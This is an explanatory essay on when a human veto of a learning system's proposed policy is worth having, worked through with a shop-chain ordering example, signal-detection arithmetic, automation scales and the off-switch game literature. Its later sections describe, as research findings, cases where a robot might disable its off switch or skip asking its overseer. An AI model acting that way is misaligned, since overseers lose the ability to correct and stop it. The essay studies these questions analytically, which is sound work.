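# When people can usefully veto an AI policy before it acts

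## What it means to veto a policy before it acts

A person vetoes a policy by deciding, before a piece of software acts, that it must not act in the proposed way. Owners face the choice of whether to allow for a veto wherever software learns its own rules from data, as in ordering systems for shops, programs that score job applicants or defendants, and AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer. They can let a new rule run and see how it performs, or they can hold it back until somebody forecasts how well it will do and a person reads the forecast and approves or rejects the rule.

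Engineers have worked on versions of this arrangement since the 1970s, when computers began to share control of undersea vehicles, process plants and aircraft. It has since become a legal matter too. Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that the EU's AI Act relies on human oversight without clearly defining what that oversight requires, and without evidence that it works.

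A veto can do harm, even though a person who sees nothing wrong with a proposal can always approve it. People also stop proposals that would have done well, and each of those vetoes loses the benefit the proposal would have brought.

### A chain of shops and its ordering software

Suppose a chain of shops has software that proposes a new ordering policy each week. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its action in each situation. Here, the policy sets how much of each product to order for each shop, given the stock on the shelves, the season and recent sales. The software is a learning system, meaning it changes its policy as it gets data, so this week's proposal may differ from last week's in ways that nobody at the chain wrote or expected.

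If the chain vetoes a proposal, the current ordering rule stays in force. Whatever happens after a veto is called the fallback. In other settings, it might be a human decision or no action at all. The value of a policy is the average result it would bring if it ran, measured against the fallback, so the fallback has a value of zero. In the example, which uses invented numbers, 80% of proposals gain €10,000 a week and the other 20% lose €30,000 a week. Running every proposal would gain an average of €2,000 a week per proposal.

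Under this definition, a proposal that turns a profit can still have a negative value if it does worse than the current rule. Value is also an average, so a good policy can have a bad week, and one such week is weak evidence that somebody should have vetoed it.

The choice of fallback also matters, because a veto is much safer where doing nothing is tolerable. A shop chain can keep using last week's rule at no great risk, but an aircraft in the air has no such option. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) used the aircraft as her example of a process that people have to stabilise because they cannot simply shut it down.

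Nobody knows the policy's value before it runs, but the chain can have a quality estimate, which is a forecast of the policy's value or its chance of success, along with how uncertain that forecast is. In the example, a proposal either gains 10 or loses 30, so the estimate only needs to give the chance of a gain. Real policies have a range of possible values, so their estimates need to give a range too.

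The reviewer is the person who may stop the proposal, here the chain's head buyer. She vetoes a proposal when she rejects it without changing it. An override is anything that replaces or changes a software decision, before or during execution, so a buyer who raises an order from 40 crates to 60 has overridden the software but not vetoed its decision. This distinction affects how to read the evidence, because in most workplaces people adjust the software's output far more freely than a yes-or-no veto would allow.

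### Before, during and after

A person can also step in while the software is running, or check its work afterwards. Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight, two terms that laws and standards tend to mix up. Control is operational and aims to prevent failures before or while the system runs. Oversight happens afterwards or at the level of policy and governance, and it works by detecting failures, repairing them, or creating incentives to avoid them next time. Under these definitions, stopping a policy is control, so a buyer who reads the forecast but can't hold back the orders has no veto. Examining a system before release, such as by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, counts as oversight, and they note that it prevents nothing unless somebody also has a means of control.

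Taking over a running process is different from vetoing a proposal, and in some ways harder. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied plans for an air traffic system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when something went wrong. They briefed working controllers, pilots and dispatchers on the future rules, then gave them invented incidents to resolve together. Controllers found early intervention hard to justify because it reduced traffic flow and added to their workload, but intervening late meant taking over when the situation was already getting worse. Software that flagged trouble for them didn't solve this problem, because it tended to do so either too early or too late.

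The same paper cites a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors could see little of what the automatic control was doing. They didn't know how their intervention would interact with its corrections, and they often left problems to grow.

A veto before execution avoids much of this. The policy hasn't begun to act, so there is no half-finished manoeuvre to take over, and if the fallback is tolerable, the reviewer can take an extra day with no harm beyond the delay. But she has no behaviour to watch. A controller in trouble can see real aircraft on the screen, while the buyer has only a forecast, so her veto is mostly worthless if the forecast is.

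An audit comes after the policy has run. It can lead people to correct a wrong decision, compensate someone or improve the policy, but it can't prevent the loss it uncovers. If a system makes a new proposal each week, one week's audit can inform the next week's veto.

### What the person approves

The reviewer may have to approve any of these:

- **A whole policy.** The buyer approves the ordering rule itself, and every order that follows from it goes out without her.
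- **A plan for one task.** She approves a schedule for stocking up before a holiday, and the software then carries out its steps.
- **A single action.** She approves one order, for one product, at one shop.

Approving a policy is very different from approving individual actions, even though we use the same word for both. Someone who approves a policy makes few decisions, each about many situations that haven't arisen yet, whereas someone who approves actions sees concrete cases, perhaps thousands of them. The definitions of value, fallback and veto also apply to plans and actions, with "the plan" or "the action" in place of "the policy".

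### The four possible outcomes

Call a proposal harmful if its value is below zero and beneficial if its value is above zero. The reviewer either vetoes it or allows it, which gives four cases:

| | Reviewer vetoes | Reviewer allows |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful proposal** | Loss avoided | Loss suffered |
| **Beneficial proposal** | Gain given up | Gain made |

Two rates summarise how well the reviewer does. The hit rate, *h*, is the share of harmful proposals that she vetoes:

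$$h = \frac{\text{harmful proposals vetoed}}{\text{all harmful proposals}}$$

The false-veto rate, *f*, is the share of beneficial proposals that she vetoes:

$$f = \frac{\text{beneficial proposals vetoed}}{\text{all beneficial proposals}}$$

Each rate is calculated from one row of the table. The share of her vetoes that were right depends on both rates and on how common harmful proposals are.

A hit rate means very little by itself. A reviewer who vetoes everything has *h* = 1, but she also has *f* = 1, and the effect is the same as switching the software off. A reviewer who decides by coin toss has both rates at one half. The gap between *h* and *f* measures skill, and whether a given gap makes the veto worth having depends on how common harmful proposals are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

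The table is hard to fill in from real records because the policies in the left-hand column never ran. The chain can look up what an allowed policy earned, but somebody has to estimate what a vetoed one would have earned. An honest buyer may therefore go for years without learning which of her vetoes were mistakes.

### Consent, exception and the scales of automation

Under approval by consent, nothing runs until the reviewer says yes, whereas under veto by exception, the proposal runs unless she stops it in the time allowed. Aviation has similar terms. *Automation management strategies: pilot preferences and operational experiences*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, defines management by consent as a mode in which the automatic system cannot act without the pilot's explicit agreement, and management by exception as one in which it can start actions by itself. The pilots generally preferred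 consent, but less so when they were busy.

The two rules differ in what happens when the reviewer does nothing. If the buyer is ill for a month, the consent rule blocks every proposal, so *h* and *f* both go to 1, while the exception rule lets every proposal through, so both go to 0. When a reviewer is overworked or bored, *h* and *f* move toward the same values. The choice between the rules is therefore partly a choice between blocking good proposals and letting bad ones through when the reviewer isn't paying attention.

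Dekker and Woods trace management by exception to industrial management around 1900, and quote Frederick Taylor's 1911 advice that a manager should see only condensed reports, after an assistant had marked whatever was unusually good or bad. In the 1970s, engineers used computers to do the assistant's job. In management by exception, the manager usually intervenes in work already under way. Veto by exception is narrower, because the proposal stays on hold until the time to veto it runs out.

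Both rules have a place on the best-known scale of automation, which comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated vehicles and their mechanical arms. In the version that Dekker and Woods print, the levels run roughly as follows:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything |
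| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, then informs the person on request |
| 9 | Acts, then itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the person |

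Approval by consent is level 5 and veto by exception is level 6. At lower levels, the computer only advises, and a person has to act for anything to happen. At higher levels, people can't veto an action because the computer has already taken it by the time they hear of it.

The scale describes how automated a system is. According to the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the scale's inventors wanted to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or it isn't. Critics then objected that the levels gave designers no guidance, but the original report was never meant to give any. A more serious limitation is that a single number has to cover everything the system does. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into four stages that can each be automated to a different degree: acquiring information,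 analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out.

This refinement is quite important for a veto. In the shop chain, software collects the sales figures, forecasts demand and picks the order quantities, and the buyer gets a say only at the last stage. This puts her at level 5 on the ten-level scale, a reasonable degree of control. But everything she knows about the proposal may have come through the stages the software runs, so if it has misread the sales data, the quality estimate she sees could well contain the same mistake.

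### How the person goes wrong

Reviewers can err by trusting the software too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other available evidence against it. It lowers *h* in the outcome table because the reviewer lets through harmful proposals she had the means to catch. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is better than the alternative, and it raises *f*. A buyer's veto rate alone doesn't show either error, since she may veto often because the proposals are bad or approve every one because she has never had a reason to refuse.

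Bainbridge mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift to stop the operators switching the process back to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to the people who have it. It would be aversion if the automatic control was running the plant better than the operators could.

Bainbridge's main argument applies even to reviewers with perfectly balanced attitudes. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to a person, who has to notice when the automation fails and correct the problem. But the automation takes away the practice this person needs. Manual skill deteriorates without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years watching a panel may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, since people build it by acting and seeing the results, and retain little of what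 they have only heard in a classroom. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

Watching is no easier. According to vigilance research she cites, even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Requiring a written log doesn't solve this, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

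Even an operator who pays full attention can't repeat the computer's reasoning in the time available, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it does the job well. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". If the computer is there because human judgement wasn't good enough, it's unclear why human judgement should win when the two disagree.

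For a veto before execution, the half-hour limit probably matters most to someone who approves a long stream of single actions, and much less to a buyer who sees one policy a week. The loss of skill applies almost fully, because after three years in which the software has set every order, the buyer's sense of what a sensible order looks like is three years out of date. The impossible task remains too, but two things can make it easier. The buyer may know something the software doesn't, such as a road closure outside one of the shops. A good quality estimate that doesn't come from the software's own reasoning also gives her something besides her instincts to check the proposal against.

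Bainbridge suggested several remedies, most of which had drawbacks. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was not possible. If people are to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a speed that they can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. She advised against making the automation fail more often to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting it. She also cited an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer's as well.

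Her last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to intervene, may require the largest investment in training the people who stand by. If a chain's software proposes a bad policy once in five years, the chain's buyer will have almost no experience of bad policies, and the chain will be paying to keep the buyer in practice for a decision she hardly ever has to make.

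## Working out whether a veto will help

The chain can work out whether a buyer's veto is worth paying for before giving her one. It needs the rates *h* and *f* from the outcome table and four other quantities: the share of proposals that are harmful (*p*), the average loss when a harmful proposal runs (*L*), the average gain when a beneficial one runs (*G*), and the cost of reviewing one proposal, including any delay (*c*). Amounts from here on are in thousands of euros a week.

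### The break-even ratio

If the chain runs every proposal, a share 1 − *p* of them gains *G* and a share *p* loses *L*:

$$V_{\text{all}} = (1-p)G - pL$$

In the example this is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. With a reviewer, a share 1 − *f* of the beneficial proposals and a share 1 − *h* of the harmful ones still run, and the chain pays *c* each time:

$$V_{\text{veto}} = (1-p)(1-f)G - p(1-h)L - c$$

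Subtracting one from the other gives what the veto adds:

$$V_{\text{veto}} - V_{\text{all}} = pLh - (1-p)Gf - c$$

The buyer avoids losses of *pLh* and gives up gains of (1 − *p*)*Gf*. In the example, the veto adds 6*h* − 8*f* − *c*, in thousands of euros. Suppose she vetoes 70% of the harmful proposals and 20% of the beneficial ones. These rates are invented, and measured ones come later. She then avoids €4,200 in losses and gives up €1,600 in gains, so the chain should keep her if a review costs less than the difference, €2,600.

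Leaving *c* aside, the veto pays when

$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{(1-p)G}{pL}$$

The right-hand side is 8/6, or 1.33, so even a fairly poor reviewer would be good enough. But if the software improves until only 2% of its proposals are harmful, the same buyer avoids 0.42 in harm and gives up 1.96 in benefits, a net loss of 1.54. The break-even ratio rises from 1.33 to 16.3. She is no worse at reviewing, but there is much less harm for her to stop and there are many more good proposals for her to stop by mistake.

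A sensible buyer should veto less often as harmful proposals become rarer. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of telling a signal from noise, gives the rule for how much less. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) gives the general formula for the best threshold, which equals the break-even ratio with the payoffs used here. The buyer should veto only if the evidence she sees is at least 1.33 times as likely to appear when a proposal is harmful as when it is beneficial, or 16.3 times as likely if only 2% of proposals are harmful. In the textbook version of the theory, where the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, a buyer as perceptive as ours who adjusted perfectly would veto about 9% of the harmful proposals and 0.3% of the beneficial ones at that 2% rate. Adjusting her threshold can therefore stop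 her vetoes from doing damage, but they would add only about €20 a week.

This doesn't mean that a veto is pointless whenever harm is rare, because the harm may be enormous. If each of those 2% lost 500 instead of 30, running everything would lose 0.2 on average, and the buyer with the original rates would turn that into a gain of 4.84. (She would still let three in ten disasters through. If one such loss would bankrupt the chain, an average is the wrong thing to look at.)

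With real policies, *L* and *G* are averages over many sizes of loss and gain, and the sum is exact only if the buyer's chance of a mistake doesn't depend on the size. Suppose half the harmful proposals lose 10 and half lose 50. A buyer who catches all the large losses and 40% of the small ones has *h* = 0.7 and avoids 5.4 in losses. If she catches all the small ones and 40% of the large ones, *h* is still 0.7, but she avoids only 3. A chain that measures *h* should therefore weight each harmful proposal by the loss it would have caused.

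The same arithmetic applies to changes in how a reviewer works. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models, rather than people, as overseers of other models' work. Letting the overseer read a detailed trace of how the work was done cut missed errors from 1.4% to zero, but raised false alarms on correct work from 39% to 60%. Among 1,000 items, half of them flawed, that's 7 fewer misses and 105 more false alarms, so the trace helps overall only if a miss does more than about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm.

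All of this assumes that *h* and *f* are constant, but they get worse as a reviewer tires. In the simulations in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), sending a reviewer all of an AI agent's actions was less safe than sending fewer.

### When the proposals lose money on average

If 40% of the proposals are harmful, running everything loses 6 on average. The buyer with *h* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.2 adds 7.2 to that, which looks like a triumph. But nobody should run this software unchecked, and the chain can get zero for free by keeping its old rule. Against that alternative, she adds

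$$(1-p)G(1-f) - pL(1-h) - c$$

which is 4.8 − 3.6 = 1.2 before cost. The veto pays here if (1 − *f*)/(1 − *h*) is more than *pL*/((1 − *p*)*G*), meaning that beneficial proposals have to get past her sufficiently more often than harmful ones do.

The fair comparison is always with the better of the two simple choices, running everything and running nothing. For the same buyer, before cost:

| Harmful share | Run everything | Run nothing | With the buyer | She adds |
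|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.2 | 0 | 7.66 | −1.54 |
| 20% | 2 | 0 | 4.6 | +2.6 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 | 3.75 | +3.75 |
| 40% | −6 | 0 | 1.2 | +1.2 |
| 50% | −10 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Her veto helps when between about 9% and 47% of proposals are harmful. It helps most at 25%, where the software without her would do no better than the chain's old rule. Above 47%, she lets through so many harmful proposals that the chain would do better to switch the software off.

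A chain rarely knows *p*, *L* and *G* this exactly, but I think rough estimates are still useful because it only needs to know which side of break-even it is on. It can check this by trying the lowest and highest plausible values. If the required ratio is somewhere between 10 and 20, a buyer whose ratio is 3.5 falls short across the whole range, and a more precise estimate of *p* wouldn't change that.

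### A cut-off on the same estimate

Running every proposal and running none are both crude rules. If the chain has a quality estimate, it can use that to decide which proposals to run without a reviewer. Suppose a proposal gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 30 if it fails, and the estimate gives it a chance *q* of success. The expected result is 10*q* − 30(1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* is above 75%. If the estimate is well calibrated, so that proposals with a stated chance of 75% succeed 75% of the time, the best automatic rule is to run every proposal with *q* above 75%.

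Suppose this cut-off blocks 60% of harmful proposals and 10% of beneficial ones. It adds 6 × 0.6 − 8 × 0.1 = 2.8, slightly more than the buyer does, and nobody has to read anything. It blocks fewer harmful proposals than she does, but only half as many beneficial ones.

The chain could use both, and have the buyer review only what passes. Of every 100 proposals, 8 harmful and 72 beneficial ones get through, so the harmful share of what she sees falls to 10%. If *h′* and *f′* are her rates on these proposals, she adds 2.4*h′* − 7.2*f′* before cost, which is positive only if *h′*/*f′* is above 3. If she does as well on them as on the full set, her ratio is 3.5 and she adds 0.24, or €240 a week. That probably doesn't cover the cost of her time.

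Another arrangement is to run the best-scoring proposals automatically, block the worst, and give the buyer those in between. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) chooses both cut-offs to get the best expected result from a fixed amount of review, then repeats this for other amounts, so that an owner can see how much each extra hour of review would improve the result. But it counts wrong acceptances only among the items accepted automatically, which assumes that the reviewer never accepts a bad one. With a fallible reviewer, the middle band would need the same calculation as everything else.

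A reviewer can beat the best automatic rule only if she knows something that the estimate leaves out. If she has only the estimate, she can't distinguish between proposals with the same estimate. Whatever fraction of them she approves, her average result will lie between the results of approving them all and rejecting them all. A rule that picks the better of those two options for each estimate will therefore do at least as well as she does.

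Estimates are often badly calibrated, and an experienced buyer learns to discount them. If she does so consistently, say by reading every 90% as 70%, the chain can build her correction into the cut-off. If her discount varies from case to case for good reasons, those reasons are the extra knowledge she needed.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes this in terms of the value of information, which is how much a signal could reduce expected losses if used optimally. Improvements on standard benchmarks raise the value of the AI's signal by itself, but a team's performance depends on the joint value of the AI's signal and the person's. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) shows how to measure what one party's information would add to the other's, both on average and case by case. This gives an upper bound on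 what pairing them could achieve, whether or not the person decides rationally. If that bound is below *c*, the chain can drop the veto without studying the buyer's habits. Statistical tests can also check whether a reviewer's actual decisions contain information the AI lacks.

### What shared mistakes do to the sum

The figure of €240 depended on the buyer doing as well on the remainder as on everything, which is a generous assumption. The harmful proposals that pass the cut-off are the ones that look good on the estimate, and if she reads the same estimate or the same sales data, they'll look good to her too. Her overall rates of 0.7 and 0.2 don't determine what happens:

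| How her vetoes relate to the cut-off's | *h′* | *f′* | She adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| She vetoes all that the cut-off blocks, plus a few more | 0.25 | 0.11 | −0.2 |
| Unrelated, for harmful and beneficial proposals alike | 0.70 | 0.20 | +0.24 |
| She catches every harmful proposal it misses, and mostly repeats its false vetoes | 1.00 | 0.11 | +1.6 |
| She repeats its catches, but makes entirely different false vetoes | 0.25 | 0.22 | −1.0 |

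So a buyer with the same two rates can add 1.6 or subtract 1. If the chain tests her on a random sample of all proposals, it learns *h* and *f* but not which row it is in. To find that out, it has to test her on proposals that have already passed the cut-off.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a related formula for a person who forms her own judgement, sees the AI's, and then either takes its advice or doesn't. Let $p_H$ and $p_{AI}$ be how often each is right alone. When they disagree, let *t* be the chance that she takes advice that is correct, and *w* the chance that she takes advice that is wrong. (The paper calls these the hit rate and the false alarm rate, which would be confusing here, because they correspond to 1 − *f* and 1 − *h*.) The pair is right with probability

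$$p_H\,p_{AI} + p_H(1-p_{AI})(1-w) + (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,t$$

The middle term covers the cases where her veto corrects the AI's mistake. If she is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, there is a 14% chance (0.7 × 0.2) that she is right and the AI is wrong. If she also gets wrong everything that the AI gets wrong, that chance falls to zero, and the best she can do is accept all its advice and match its 80%.

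The paper also found that people who were poor at telling good advice from bad could still do well by accepting most of it, if the AI was more accurate than they were. A reviewer with a veto but little extra knowledge should therefore almost always approve, so the chain may gain little from paying her to review.

### The off-switch game

So far the chain has decided whether to have a veto. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine would itself have reason to allow one. In their game, a robot wants the best result for a human but is uncertain how good its proposed action would be for her. It can act at once, which brings her the value *U*. It can switch itself off, which brings zero. Or it can tell her what it proposes and wait, and she then either lets it act or switches it off. Write π(*U*) for the probability that she lets it act. The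 robot's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

This is how much the veto adds over the better of running everything and running nothing, assuming no review cost. The calculation is the same for the chain and the robot because the robot's only goal in the game is to serve the human's interests.

Their main theorem concerns a rational human, who knows *U* and lets the robot act exactly when *U* isn't negative. Then

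$$\Delta = \min\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\}$$

which is never negative, and is strictly positive if the robot thinks that the action could turn out either way. Perfect vetoes in the shop example add the smaller of 8 and 6, so 6. This is the most that any reviewer could add, and it's also what the chain's own sum gives for *h* = 1 and *f* = 0. The robot gains by waiting even if it's quite confident in its proposal, because a rational human stops it only when stopping it is better.

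The theorem confirms the common intuition that a veto can't hurt, but only for cases where the human knows the value of the action, asking her has no downside, the game lasts one round, and she is the only source of information about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if there were another source, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn about *U* from that source, and then decide.

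Her choices must also depend on *U*. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting for her decision could never beat the better of acting and switching off. In the shop, a buyer who tosses a coin has *h* = *f* = 0.5 and subtracts 1.

### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the robot is certain that its action is worth 10, and the human would stop it one time in five. Waiting then lowers the expected value from 10 to 8. When the robot is this certain, waiting is optimal only if the human is rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds the same pattern in a version of the game built around machine learning. If the human is less than fully rational, the robot must be uncertain for it to leave the switch alone, though uncertainty is not sufficient.

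Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. An off switch within the child's reach would be a bad idea, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler wouldn't know when to stop it.

To study the cases in between, they model a human who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake:

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

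She makes more mistakes as β increases. At β = 0 she is rational, and as β approaches infinity her choices become as random as a coin toss. In the shop example, β = 10 gives *h* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.27, and her vetoes add about 3.6. At β = 30 they add about 1, and somewhere above 60 they begin to subtract. The model favors the veto in this example because a harmful proposal loses three times what a beneficial one gains, so she notices it more easily.

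If the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here π′ is how fast her chance of approving rises as the action gets better, and *C* is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done without her. The first term is the benefit of her judgement, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the loss from waiting would be if her overrulings were random.

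The robot that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied did best when its uncertainty matched its evidence. When they made it more uncertain than that, it was more willing to wait but produced less value, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. This is a reason for the chain to put accurate error bars on the quality estimate, since an overconfident estimate would understate how much the buyer can help and an underconfident one would overstate it.

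Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, objected that normally distributed beliefs and this particular formula for mistakes are usually unrealistic. The shop example supports their point about normal beliefs. When 2% of proposals are harmful, perfect vetoes add 0.6. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance gives only 0.12, a fifth of the correct value, because it doesn't capture the rare, heavy loss.

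Their version allows any belief and any pattern of mistakes. It treats a fallible human as a rational one who, with some probability, has the opposite of her real preferences, which is odd as psychology but makes ordinary game theory applicable. The robot's best choice then depends on only five numbers. These are the chance that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the chance that the human decides correctly in each case. In the letters used here, they are 1 − *p*, *G*, −*L*, 1 − *f* and *h*, and the expected value of waiting is

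$$(1-p)(1-f)G - p(1-h)L$$

This is the chain's formula without the review cost, and the shop figures again give 4.6, compared with 2 for acting at once. Using only five numbers requires the human's chance of a mistake to depend only on whether the action is good or bad, not on how good or bad it is. Otherwise, the calculation must again include the weighting by size of loss.

### When the software knows things the reviewer doesn't

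Unlike the human in the original game, a buyer doesn't know everything she needs, and her software may have read millions of receipts she has never seen. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when each side sees only part of the situation, a robot can do better by not asking, even if the human is perfectly rational.

In their example, an assistant has a piece of code that will delete some files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy type, made for 1.0, or the modern type, made for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code pays:

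| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best response is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which yields 1 on average. Legacy code does little harm on either version, so the assistant can run it without asking and ask only about modern code, which raises the average to 7/4. The whole gain comes from legacy code on version 1.0, which she would have blocked because she couldn't tell it from the modern code that would crash her computer.

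Garber and colleagues also prove a general result that matches the argument about the cut-off. If the assistant's observations add nothing to the human's, there is an optimal arrangement in which it always asks her. If hers add nothing to the assistant's, or if she can pass on everything she knows before the decision, there is one in which it never asks. The chain can often arrange something like this advance sharing. If the buyer's only advantage is knowing about road closures, the chain could feed them into the estimate.

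An AI should sometimes consult a better-informed reviewer less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI should always ask a human who sees only the first digit of the version number, which gives an average payoff of 1. If she sees the full number, the AI should ask her about only one of the two types of code, and the average rises to 4/3. Her extra knowledge lets the AI run the code in a better set of cases, and reaching that set happens to require fewer questions. So how often a system consults people is a poor measure of how much their knowledge contributes.

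Garber and colleagues worry about a machine that skips the question even when skipping it gives the human a better result, because the payoffs in a model may not capture everything she cares about. The machine could then avoid her veto in pursuit of the wrong thing. They assume that both sides share the same payoffs, that the human is rational, that there is one round, and that her feedback is free. According to them, earlier work by Freedman and Gleave showed that the original game's main results fail without free feedback. In the shop, the cost of feedback is *c*, and if a review costs more than 6, even perfect vetoes aren't worth having.

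*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) does include a penalty for asking. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. The grab is worth +430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is about to give way. The robot's sensors can detect a failing bracket, but the operator can't see the bracket and puts the chance of a fault at 30%. She therefore values the grab at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and would let it go ahead. She would refuse only if she put the chance of a fault above 34%.

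This time, the robot knows the bracket is faulty. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and achieves nothing if she would approve anyway, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack falls. Tong calls the set of such situations a "slab" of avoidable harm. The harm is avoidable because both sides want the same outcome and together have enough information to get it.

The failure disappears if both understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a fault. The operator can then infer the fault from the question, and she stops the grab. Even if the robot sees only a 50% chance that she would mind the fault, this protocol gains 96 on average over never asking. Without the protocol, she can still learn over repeated rounds, either by watching stacks fall or because the robot keeps asking until she works out what the questions mean.

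For the chain, this means a referral carries information only if the software is selective. If every proposal goes to the buyer, she learns nothing from receiving one and falls back on her general impression of the software. But the remedy relies on a robot that detects the fault and shares the operator's goals. Software that missed a problem has no basis for referring it, and those are the cases in which the chain most needs a buyer who knows something the software doesn't.

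### How much of the outcome the reviewer determines

Laws and company policies often require a "human in the loop" without any sum of this kind. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to calculate how much such a person contributes. Let *Y* be the machine's classification and *Z* what finally happens. The human's share is

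$$\text{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}$$

where *H*(*Z*) is the entropy of *Z*, a standard measure of how uncertain it is, and *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains for somebody who already knows *Y*. If the person always does what the machine recommends, knowing *Y* settles everything and her share is 0. If her choices have nothing to do with *Y*, her share is 1.

They applied this to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets and leaves the decision to fire to an operator. The operator's share depends mainly on how well she and the machine can each tell targets from other objects. When the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, a rational operator's share falls below 20%, and beyond three times it is close to zero. In the model, it makes no difference whether she must authorise each shot or can only abort it. Her share rises if she and the designers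 disagree strongly about how bad different mistakes are, because she then has reason to act against the machine's advice even if it distinguishes targets better than she does.

Real people may not step back this far. Douer and Meyer tested the model in two laboratory experiments, and its predictions correlated strongly with both people's measured shares and how responsible they felt. But participants who were bad at the task and had a much better system to help them relied on it too little, and so took on a larger share than the model recommends. This suggests that weak reviewers may veto a much better system too often.

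A low share is a good reason to doubt that a reviewer is doing anything, but a high share is no evidence that she helps, because the share measures influence, not benefit. A buyer who ignores the software and tosses a coin has a share of 100%. The buyer who reviews what the cut-off lets through, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the cut-off's, has a share of 67%, but she adds only 0.24 to the 2.8 that the cut-off brings. If her vetoes repeat the cut-off's and add a few more, her share is still 49%, but she makes the result worse.

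The weapon example also assumes that the operator and the machine observe unrelated features of each object, that she knows how good the machine is, and that she uses its advice optimally. The basic measure requires the whole arrangement to be stable over time, which is difficult for a learning system. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating at intervals until the figure stabilizes. A chain whose software changes every week has the same problem with *p*, *h* and *f*, and a veto that was worthwhile last year may now cost more than it saves.

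## Choosing what the person approves, when, and how often

The rates *h* and *f* partly depend on the job the chain gives its reviewer. The same buyer will catch more bad proposals if she studies one policy a week than if she clicks through hundreds of orders a day. Her mistakes also do less harm if the chain has a decent fallback. The chain settles most of this before she reviews anything, when it decides what she approves, what her silence means, how long she has, what happens after a veto, and how many proposals reach her.

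### A policy, a plan or an action

Suppose the chain has 50 shops with 2,000 products each. If the buyer approves the policy, she makes one decision a week and can spend a whole day on it. If she approves every order, she makes 100,000 decisions a week, which would take about 139 hours at five seconds each.

A buyer who approves individual orders would also catch different mistakes from one who approves the whole policy. If a new policy orders 3% too much of everything, no single order looks wrong, and the error is visible only in the totals. But a policy that does well on average may still send 4,000 punnets of strawberries to a shop closed for repairs. A buyer who reads the orders will probably stop that one, which she wouldn't see if she read only the policy's forecast. Approving actions therefore makes most sense when the mistakes are rare, large and recognisable from a single case.

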